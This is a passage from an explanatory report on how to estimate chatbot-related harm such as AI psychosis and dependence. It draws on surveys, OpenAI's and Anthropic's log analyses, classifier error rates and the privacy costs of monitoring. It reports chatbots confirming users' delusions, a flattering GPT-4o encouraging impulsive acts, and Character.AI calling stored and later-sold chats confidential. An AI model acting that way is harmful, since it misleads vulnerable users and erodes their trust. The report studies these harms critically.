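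Randomised response and list experiments can't help people report events they have forgotten or problems they don't recognise, so these methods would help most with dependence that a person recognises and finds embarrassing. The surrounding questions also affect what people admit, since people admitted less fraud when asked about it in a survey about crime.

### A blog's readers report on their friends

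The relatives who reported to the Human Line Project chose to do so, but a survey can also reach people who would never have thought of reporting and ask them about their friends and family.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried this in a 2025 survey of readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and described the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He did not tell readers the topic beforehand, so that people with relevant experiences would not be more likely to respond. He received 4,156 responses.

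The main question was whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis. Alexander defined this as the reader, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Of those who responded, 98.1% said no and 1.7% said yes, and a few knew of more than one case, which made 77 cases in all. To turn this into a rate, he assumed that the average reader had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends:

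*4,156 readers × 150 people = 623,400 people*

*77 ÷ 623,400 = about 1 in 8,000*

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and called it a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. This was his estimate under a loose definition. For a strict one, he read the readers' descriptions. Sixty-six were clear enough to classify, and six of these did not seem psychotic, for example because they were about an AI romance. He sorted the other 60:

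| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| The person had another major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| The person had no known risk factor and picked up odd ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| The person had no known risk factor and seemed fully psychotic | 6 |

The last group has six of the 60 cases, so Alexander put the strict rate at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 40,000.

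The strict definition limits cases by the person's history as well as by the severity of their illness. It excludes a man with bipolar disorder whom a chatbot persuaded to stop his medication, even if the consequences were severe. The definition is close to what John Torous calls a catalyst case, and Vanderbilt's raters put 3 of their 28 patients in that category, also about a tenth. The loose rate is more relevant to the harm that chatbots may do to people who are already ill.

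### Scaling up from the people one knows

Alexander's calculation is a simple form of the network scale-up method, which public health researchers use to estimate how many people inject drugs or sell sex. The researchers behind *Population size estimation of female sex workers using network scale-up method* applied it in the Iranian city of Kermanshah, with this formula:

*size of the hidden group = total population × (members of the group whom respondents know ÷ all the people whom respondents know)*

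In a country of 100 million adults, Alexander's figures would give 100 million × 77 ÷ 623,400, or about 12,400 cases. The calculation includes adults who never use a chatbot, so the rate among users would be somewhat higher.

The size of each person's circle is hard to know. The Iranian researchers assumed that each man knew 90 women of reproductive age and each woman 120. *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator* describes a common alternative, which is to ask about a group whose size is on record. Alexander asked his readers about Michaels and identical twins. If each reader's circle had 150 people, the answers implied that 1.2% of people are called Michael and 0.3% have an identical twin. The real figures are about 1.3% and 0.4%.

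One can also run this calculation backwards to estimate the size of the average reader's circle. If 1.2% of 150 people are Michaels, the average reader counted 1.8 of them. If 1.3% of everyone is a Michael, a circle needs about 138 people to contain 1.8. The twins imply a circle of about 113. The loose rate would be 1 in 7,500 with a circle of 138 and 1 in 6,100 with a circle of 113, so guessing 150 made little difference.

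Formal studies define a circle more carefully. *Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, 2025) analysed a survey in Jordan that counted people only if they and the respondent knew each other by sight and name, lived in the same governorate, and had been in contact in the past year. Even with this definition, the estimate of the average circle in one governorate was imprecise, at 430 people with a 95% interval from 55 to 1,605.

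According to *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014), the basic method assumes that people in the hidden group are spread evenly across everyone's circles, that respondents know who belongs to the group, and that they report accurately. Alexander's checks test the third assumption and, to some extent, the first. They don't test the second, because people know which of their friends are called Michael, but James's friends did not know about his delusion.

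Researchers correct for this with a visibility factor, the share of a person's acquaintances who know that the person belongs to the group. Suppose that only one friend in four would know about a case. The readers' 77 cases would then stand for 308:

*77 ÷ 0.25 = 308*

*308 ÷ 623,400 = about 1 in 2,000*

The strict rate would become about 1 in 20,000 if the same factor applied, but it probably doesn't. People are more likely to notice when a friend becomes fully psychotic than when a friend stays up at night thinking about a theory of crystals. Milder cases therefore need a larger correction, so Alexander's table probably understates their share.

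The one-in-four figure is invented. *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction* (Haghdoost, Ahmadi Gohari and colleagues, 2018) draws on 15 studies, but it was published four years before ChatGPT was released. To measure visibility for chatbot harm, researchers could ask patients like Vanderbilt's how many of their friends and relatives had known about the chatbot.

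Isolation causes a separate error. Respondents will report too few people who have small social networks, even if every acquaintance of those people knows they belong to the group being counted. Maghsoudi, Baneshi and colleagues (2014), in *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation*, set out to measure this bias, along with low visibility, among people in Iran who injected drugs or sold sex. The researchers asked these people and members of the general public how many people they knew with each of 20 first names. A group whose members know fewer people with those names has smaller networks.

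Chatbot users with problems may well know few people. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close contacts were somewhat more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company. If people with chatbot-associated delusions had half as many acquaintances as others, and only one in four of those acquaintances knew about the delusions, the loose rate would rise to about 1 in 1,000. The problem is worse for emotional dependence, because a person who has dropped most of their friends has fewer people left who could report it.

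Some errors could make the estimate too high. Readers decided for themselves what counted as a sign of AI psychosis, and someone who has just read about Brooks may see one in a friend's new enthusiasm for a theory of physics. Leaving out the six cases that did not seem psychotic and the 16 people who had only picked up odd ideas lowers the loose rate to about 1 in 12,000. But some of those 16 thought the AI had "awoken" and might count as deluded if they held that belief firmly enough. Alexander also recorded no risk factor when a reader mentioned none, though the reader may not have known about a friend's earlier diagnosis.

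The yearly rate depends on when the cases happened. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years, and the question about whether people had shown signs had no start date. If the 77 cases were spread evenly over two years, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 16,000. The cluster of 2025 dates in the Human Line Project's reports somewhat supports Alexander's assumption.

His readers are unusual too. He expects them to use AI more than most people and to be more open to strange ideas, but also to be richer, better educated and better informed about how chatbots work. He thinks these differences roughly cancel out, but this is a guess. He also points out that readers' friends are more typical than the readers are. He found no difference between Americans and others. This is mildly reassuring, although readers of the same blog in two countries may have more in common with each other than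 with their neighbours.

Alexander also worried that two readers might report the same friend's case. This shouldn't bias the result, because those readers also count that friend twice among the 623,400 people. But overlap does mean that the 77 reports contain less information than 77 separate cases would.

Alexander offered the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since no one else had attempted one. Even that may overstate its accuracy for the loose rate, because plausible corrections for visibility and isolation raise it tenfold. The survey is better evidence that noticeable cases are rare. If 1 person in 100 had visibly lost touch with reality through a chatbot, the average respondent would have known one or two, but 98% knew none.

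### Recruiting through people in the same position

Respondent-driven sampling finds members of a hidden population through each other. Researchers start with a few members they can already reach, called seeds. Each seed answers the survey, gets coupons to hand to other members, and is paid for each one who takes part. The recruits then get coupons of their own. Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, explain that after about six or more rounds, the sample should no longer depend much on who the seeds were.

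People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give each participant a weight of one divided by the number of group members they know. Suppose ten participants have all had a chatbot-associated delusion. Five went to hospital and each know 20 others who have had one, while the five who did not go each know five. The raw share who went to hospital is 50%. The first five have a combined weight of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 and the others 5 ÷ 5 = 1, so the weighted share is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. By itself, this method shows the make-up of the hidden population but not its size.

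The method assumes that chains of acquaintances connect everyone in the population. That is plausible for people who inject drugs, who usually need to know a supplier and often know other customers. But a chatbot user needs only a phone, so a woman who talks to her companion app every night may know nobody else who does. In that case, no coupon can reach her. If she were a seed, she would have no one to pass her coupons to, and her weight would be undefined because it is calculated by dividing by the number of other users she knows.

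The referral chains that continued would include mostly people who had already found each other. A study that started with Brooks, for example, would probably reach only people in the Human Line Project. The method might work better for people with AI partners who meet in online forums, but those people have at least some human company.

Participants are also supposed to hand out coupons at random, but in practice they favour certain people. *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for several such preferences at once. If participants are twice as likely to recruit someone of their own age, for example, researchers can adjust the weights. The correction cannot account for people whom nobody could have recruited.

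Visokay and colleagues asked garment workers in Bangladesh to list their contacts, then picked names from the lists at random so that participants could not choose the contacts themselves. They advise against using this method with stigmatised groups. In a study of harm from chatbots, it would mean asking people to name everyone they know who has fallen in love with a chatbot or come to believe that one is alive.

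A random sample of the whole population can include isolated people, who may have no friends to report on them. But if Alexander's loose rate is right, a survey of 100,000 people would include only about 12 who had shown signs of AI psychosis, and some of them would not recognize that anything was wrong.

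## What OpenAI and Anthropic counted in their own logs

A chatbot company doesn't have to recruit participants because it already stores what its users type. Its records include users who have no friends to report on them and users who would tell a survey that nothing is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both searched their stored conversations for signs of trouble and published rates. Their samples are much larger than those from any other source, but neither company counted people whom a chatbot had harmed.

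### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for ChatGPT.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
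| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of people come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The three shares of users add up to 0.37%, but the categories overlap, so the share of users in at least one category could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

For each category, OpenAI wrote a "taxonomy", a guide that describes the signs to look for in a conversation and good and bad ways for ChatGPT to respond. These guides serve as its case definitions. The one for emotional reliance separates healthy use from problems such as an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships or wellbeing, or keeps them from meeting their obligations. The woman who gave up calls with her friends for a companion app would fit that description.

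The count matches the harm less closely for delusions. The mental health guide includes milder signs, such as an isolated delusion, but the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies. It might not have included Allan Brooks, who never went to hospital, but it would include a man whose schizophrenia began ten years before ChatGPT existed if he wrote about the voices he was hearing.

OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers thoughts over a year and OpenAI's covers explicit signs in a week, so the difference between them does not measure ChatGPT's effect.

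A weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly share, which would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 52 times as high, or 3.6%, if different people did each week.

The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because people in a crisis also ask ChatGPT about other things. If users with signs of psychosis or mania wrote as many messages on average as other users, about one in seven of their messages contained such a sign (0.01 ÷ 0.07). If they wrote five times as many, about one in 35 did.

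### What the clinicians agreed about

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them read over 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies in serious situations and judged whether each was desirable. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

This agreement doesn't show whether the 0.07% is accurate, because two psychiatrists can agree that a user is psychotic and still disagree about what ChatGPT should have written. The announcement has no similar figure for how often clinicians agreed about the users, or how often they agreed with OpenAI's classifier.

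Even for replies, the agreement is weaker than it sounds, because some of it would occur by chance. If the clinicians called about half of the replies desirable, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54, close to the 0.52 for delusions in the support group's reports.

The announcement also contains test scores that readers can mistake for rates in real use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that OpenAI admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. That number apparently comes from a test in which the updated model met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic.

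OpenAI makes one claim of improvement in real traffic, that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80%. Even if this is true, the number of users in distress could have stayed the same.

### How false flags swamp a rare condition

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

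Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of true cases) and a specificity of 99.9% (it doesn't flag 99.9% of other users).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| All users | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are true cases:

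*precision = 630 ÷ 1,629 = 39%*

The classifier wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unaffected users, but there are more than 1,400 unaffected users for every true case, so most of its flags are wrong. A company that published the flagged share without correcting for this would report 0.16%, more than double the true rate.

If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can recover the true share with the same correction that works for surveys. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, which here is 0.1%:

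*(0.1629% flagged − 0.1% false alarms) ÷ (90% sensitivity − 0.1% false alarms) = 0.07%*

Problems arise when the company's estimates of the classifier's error rates are slightly wrong. The classifier has flagged the same 1,629 users in each row below, and the rows differ only in the error rates the company assumes.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated cases per million |
|---|---|---|
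| 90% | 99.9% (both correct) | 700 |
| 70% | 99.9% | 900 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1,261 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 1,255 |
| 90% | 99.85% | 144 |
| 90% | 99.8% | Less than zero |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity shifts the estimate about as far as an error of 40 points in the sensitivity. Measuring specificity that precisely requires a very large sample. If clinicians confirmed that 10,000 users were unaffected, the classifier should flag about ten of them, but it could easily flag five or 18 by chance. The estimate could then be from zero to almost 1,300 cases per million. With 100,000 such users, the range would still be about 460 to 910.

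It is easier to have clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations and measure the precision directly, which doesn't require knowing the specificity. If they confirm 155 out of 400, then about 630 of the 1,629 flags are correct, give or take 80.

This still leaves the cases the classifier missed. In the example, 70 of them are among the 998,371 unflagged users, so clinicians would have to check about 14,000 people to find one.

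OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sensitivity, specificity or precision of its classifiers, or make clear whether 0.07% is the raw share of flagged users or a corrected estimate. If it is the raw share, false positives alone could account for the entire figure at a specificity of 99.93%. If there were no false positives and sensitivity was 50%, the true share would be 0.14%. OpenAI does say that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

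False flags also take up reviewers' time. At 1,629 flagged users per million, 800 million weekly users would produce about 1.3 million cases a week. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each and worked 35 hours a week could check 420, so OpenAI would need about 3,100 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the actual team as tiny and unable to keep up.

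### What OpenAI has published since

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within six months to a year to show whether its changes had made the problems less common. The new data might not show this, because OpenAI had warned that its methods would change and that later measurements might not be comparable.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports higher scores on difficult test conversations, including a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. These scores measure how ChatGPT behaves in simulated emergencies and don't estimate how many users have real ones.

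In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is a poor measure of how long the heaviest users spend. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, the overall average would still be below 15 minutes as long as the other 98% averaged less than about 12.

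凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Reuters, adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work. But some would have stopped anyway, and only a comparison with teenagers who saw no reminder could show how many.

### How Anthropic sorted 1.5 million conversations

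OpenAI looked for users in trouble, while *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort the user's judgment. The paper calls this disempowerment and divides it into three kinds. In reality distortion, the user comes to believe something false, for example because Claude agrees that the neighbours are spying on her. In value judgment distortion, she adopts Claude's view of what is right or wrong, perhaps about whether her boyfriend is "toxic". In action distortion, she acts against her own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote and that she would never have written herself.

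A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the team mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It used the same four levels to rate circumstances that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it and treating it as an authority.

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations, drawn at random from a week of consumer traffic in December 2025. The analysis had four stages:

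1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations with the help of written guides. Wherever it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
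3. Opus described what the user and Claude had done in these conversations.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers could read these summaries without seeing anyone's chats, which is the purpose of Clio, the Anthropic tool they used.

All the rates come from the screening and the ratings. The descriptions and summaries provide the examples.

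| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1,140 conversations. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in about 720, or one in ten of the roughly 7,200 conversations in which Opus had found moderate or severe potential. Those 720 include conversations with only moderate potential, so the last column isn't a subset of the one before it.

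To count as actual reality distortion, a conversation had to contain a false belief and explicit evidence that the user held it because of what Claude had written. A statement like "I'm convinced now" was sufficient evidence, unlike "That makes sense". Role-play didn't count, and the model classifying the conversations had to label doubtful cases "unknown".

Some of the summaries describe what the press would call AI psychosis. Users believed that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied "CONFIRMED". But false beliefs are a much wider category than delusions. The distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt. The 0.048% would include a man whom Claude persuades that his ex-girlfriend still loves him, and a woman who accepts an invented diagnosis.

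### How far to trust the ratings

One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which produced 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. Opus chose the same level in 74.3% of cases and was within one level in 96.3%, or all but 13.

The team included extra conversations that an early classifier had rated severe, since a random 50 would probably have contained none. This is a sensible way to test whether Opus identifies severe cases, but it can't show how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation severe, which matters more when only one conversation in 1,300 gets that rating.

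The first stage limits false positives, because Opus can't wrongly flag a conversation it never reads. But if Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would account for almost all of the 1,140 rated severe. It is more likely to have mistaken moderate potential for severe. Moderate potential for reality distortion was about five times as common as severe potential, so if Opus rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those conversations would make up more than half of the severe total.

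The screening also misses some real cases. When the team ran both models on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found anything moderate or severe. It discarded a smaller share of the severe ones, so correcting for the missed cases would raise 0.076% to at most about 0.086%.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound. A user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back, or may come back but not want to discuss it with the chatbot that gave the advice. A user who adopts a false belief may never say so, or may say so the next day in a new conversation, which the classifier won't connect to the earlier one. The absence of any value judgment distortion shows how demanding the rules were. For a case to count, the user had to adopt one of Claude's values and then disown it in the same conversation.

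All of these are reasons why the classifier would miss cases. The figure is a lower bound only if the classifier misses more cases than it wrongly flags, and there is little evidence about how many it wrongly flags. The team adjusted the classifier until it agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched for those examples. That is a fair argument against a very high false alarm rate, but 720 conversations out of 1.5 million is so few that even a low rate could account for a good part of them.

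Opus also had only the chat as evidence of whether each belief was false. A woman who writes that her husband is tracking her phone may be right. The true rate is probably still higher than 0.048% because so many people don't report harm, but the study doesn't prove it.

### Conversations are not people

The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% is a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure is a share of users and describes their state of mind, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations and describes a risk.

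We can't convert a share of conversations into a share of users without knowing how those conversations are spread among users. Suppose 100,000 people have ten conversations each, and 760 of the million conversations have severe potential for reality distortion. Those 760 could come from 760 people with one each, which would put 0.76% of users at risk, or from 76 people with ten each, which would put only 0.076% at risk. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind, and they rightly don't estimate how many users that represents.

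The rate also depends on what else people use the chatbot for. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude's conversations and has almost no potential for distortion. Leaving it out would raise the rate from 0.076% to about 0.13%. The paper finds moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A companion app, which hardly anyone uses to write code, could have a far higher overall rate than Claude even if it behaved no worse in any given conversation.

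### Users liked the conversations that Anthropic flagged

Claude users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 563,612 conversations rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its values and regretted it, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

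Some of this difference in ratings comes from how the categories are defined. The signs of value judgment and action distortion often include regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of reality distortion include statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from pleased users. It may well also be true that people notice when a chatbot has led them into a bad decision but not when it has misled them about the facts, which fits with what relatives report about loss of insight.

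A company can't treat a thumbs-down as a report of harm. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of all the conversations they rate, and to 85% of the harmful ones. Then they give a thumbs-down to 20% of all rated conversations, but to only 15% of the harmful ones. Staff who looked for harm among the thumbs-down conversations would find it a quarter less often than if they picked rated conversations at random.

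People also rate responses before they know how things turned out. A user may give a thumbs-up to a message Claude wrote for her to send to her sister, and the rating stays even if she learns a week later that her sister has blocked her. A thumbs-down can be about something as minor as a wrong date. When OpenAI had AI models review conversations for bad behaviour by its chatbots, users seemed not to have noticed some of the problems the review found.

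Pleasing users can itself cause harm. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched in April 2025 was unusually flattering, and it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI didn't catch this before the launch.

Conversations that users rate aren't typical. About 1% of them showed signs of actual reality distortion in August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in ordinary traffic that December. Anthropic notes that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

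This makes it hard to interpret the rise in moderate and severe potential that the team found in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse, or people may have begun to confide in it more. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people clicked to complain about them and personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

### What a log leaves out

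The invented woman who stops seeing her friends over a winter would hardly show up in these counts, because each of her evening chats might be pleasant and ordinary. In its guides, Anthropic instructs the model to look for explicit statements such as "I can't function without you" and not to treat heavy use as a sign of a problem, which is a good rule because plenty of people use Claude all day for work. But a person can become dependent without ever writing such a sentence, and the evidence would then be in the pattern of their use over several months.

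Anthropic's team read each conversation separately, so it could not see such a pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards have a similar weakness and suggests studying users over time. OpenAI has also said that some risks appear only across separate conversations. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or attachment.

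No company sees what its users type into another company's chatbot. Brooks's delusion grew in conversations with ChatGPT and ended in conversation with Gemini, so neither OpenAI's logs nor Google's would contain the whole episode.

Logs contain even less about life outside the chat. If a user writes that she has left her husband, the classifier can't be used to determine whether he was violent or whether she left a decent man on a chatbot's advice. Some users make things up, and some are writing fiction. The Anthropic summaries include long role-plays about suicidal characters in which it was unclear whether the users were describing themselves.

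These counts also cannot show what a chatbot caused. Sharma and colleagues found that actual distortion was more common among users who were vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. Claude may do more damage to such people, or they might have reached the same beliefs without it. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. If Claude had not confirmed the belief, the process might have stopped or only slowed down. The paper calls for interviews and randomised trials, which could help to distinguish between these possibilities.

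### Companies that count their own harm

OpenAI and Anthropic profit from the products they are measuring. They choose the definitions and classifiers and decide whether to publish the results. Platformer's Casey Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, argues that even while OpenAI tries to reduce emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it will try to make people depend on it in general.

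A company can also avoid bad numbers by not looking for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in Khaleej Times, reports that when users began to lose touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The MIT Media Lab copy of the article adds that a study with OpenAI found troubling results about heavy users in March 2025. Safety researchers suggested reminders to take a break but were unsure how hard to push the product team, and the idea lapsed for months. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed. They may have been right, but OpenAI is in a good position to run a larger study of its own users.

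Another weakness of Anthropic's study is that Claude was used to judge Claude's own responses. A model that tends to praise grand theories might praise one in a conversation and then, as the judge, fail to flag that praise as a problem. The human ratings partly protect against this, but they covered only 50 conversations.

Neither company published flattering numbers. OpenAI's figures led to headlines about a million suicidal users, though it released them in an announcement about how much ChatGPT had improved. Anthropic reported that people prefer some of the conversations that may harm them, an awkward finding for a company that collects user ratings. It also published the full instructions it gave its classifiers, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot. Two of the four authors work outside Anthropic.

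Outsiders can test a company's detection by pretending to be users. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts. None of the parents got an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to 凤凰网.

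If the testers are right, the alerts have poor sensitivity, at least for new accounts. But an alert to a parent may need stronger evidence than a flag in a weekly count, so the result doesn't show how sensitive the count behind the 0.15% is. Tests with fake accounts also can't show how many real teenagers are in danger.

Only the companies can count that, so their figures are worth using despite the conflict of interest, but it makes sense to ask for the missing error rates. OpenAI could let independent clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations, from users who agreed to it, and publish the classifier's precision. Hospitals could help measure its sensitivity. If the 28 patients at Vanderbilt had all used ChatGPT and the classifier had flagged 20 of them, its sensitivity for cases that severe would be 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 87%. The patients would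 first have to let a technology company connect their medical records to their chats, which would be especially hard for anyone who had just recovered from the belief that such a company was watching them.

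## The privacy cost of finding harm in private conversations

Many people write freely to chatbots because they expect no one to read what they write, and chatbots have encouraged that belief. When Character.AI's users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space", according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). When two consumer groups tested a "therapist" on the same platform, it told them that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me", as Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Character.AI was storing the chats, and in 2026 it put them up for sale.

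Searching chats for harm finds people who won't report it, but some of them may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about the search. Suppose 1,000 users a week write about plans to kill themselves, and a classifier flags 800 of them. The company announces that it looks for such messages, and a quarter of the users stop writing them. The classifier then flags 600, and the company reports a 25% fall even though just as many people are planning suicide. The 250 who stopped also no longer see a crisis line's number in the chat.

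### Do people hold back when someone may be reading?

Nobody seems to have measured this chilling effect among chatbot users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists a loss of user trust among the risks of Anthropic's tool for analysing chats but does not test for it. The closest evidence comes from other settings.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had an animated on-screen interviewer ask people personal questions. Some participants believed software controlled the interviewer, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was software reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed sadness more openly.

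People also hold back when an answer could have consequences. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) studied American soldiers who had to complete a routine health screening after a combat deployment. Soldiers from the same brigade reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on an anonymous survey as on the screening. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects lost readers after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance.

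The soldiers had careers to protect, and the Wikipedia readers may have feared their government. A chatbot user may have neither worry, or may forget a privacy notice within a week. But Eom and colleagues' interviewee, who felt punished when ChatGPT's replies became guarded, had a reason to avoid the subject next time. Some chilling effect therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown.

OpenAI could compare how many users wrote about violence or suicide before and after it announced in August 2025 that staff review some chats and may contact the police. But it had also made GPT-5 the default model that month, which could have changed what people wrote. A better test would be to show a prominent reminder about monitoring to a random half of new users and compare the two halves.

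The main ways of finding harm in chats differ in who reads them and what can happen to the user afterwards.

| Design | Who or what reads the chats | What can happen to the user | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counting (Clio) | Language models, while researchers see only group summaries | Nothing in research use, but a ban is possible in safety use | Rare harms and those that build up over months |
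| Flagging individuals (ChatGPT) | Software, then human reviewers | An alert to a chosen contact, a ban or a police referral | Delusion and dependence without threats or self-harm |
| Donated logs | Researchers and their software | Whatever the donor agreed to | People who are unwilling or too unwell to agree |
| Published counts (SB 243) | Only the operator's existing systems | Nothing | Anything that does not set off a crisis notice |

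### Counting groups with Clio

Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, is the tool behind Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations. A standard research run has five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
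3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In a test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to analyse nearly everything its users write.

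The method relies on several imperfect layers of privacy protection, not a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy would provide such a guarantee by adding enough random noise that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the results, but Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to written summaries.

Readers can sometimes work out the size of a small group even when it is hidden. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. If the software hides the high-frustration category, a reader can still work out that it contains one conversation. This matters only if the reader can also work out whose conversation it was.

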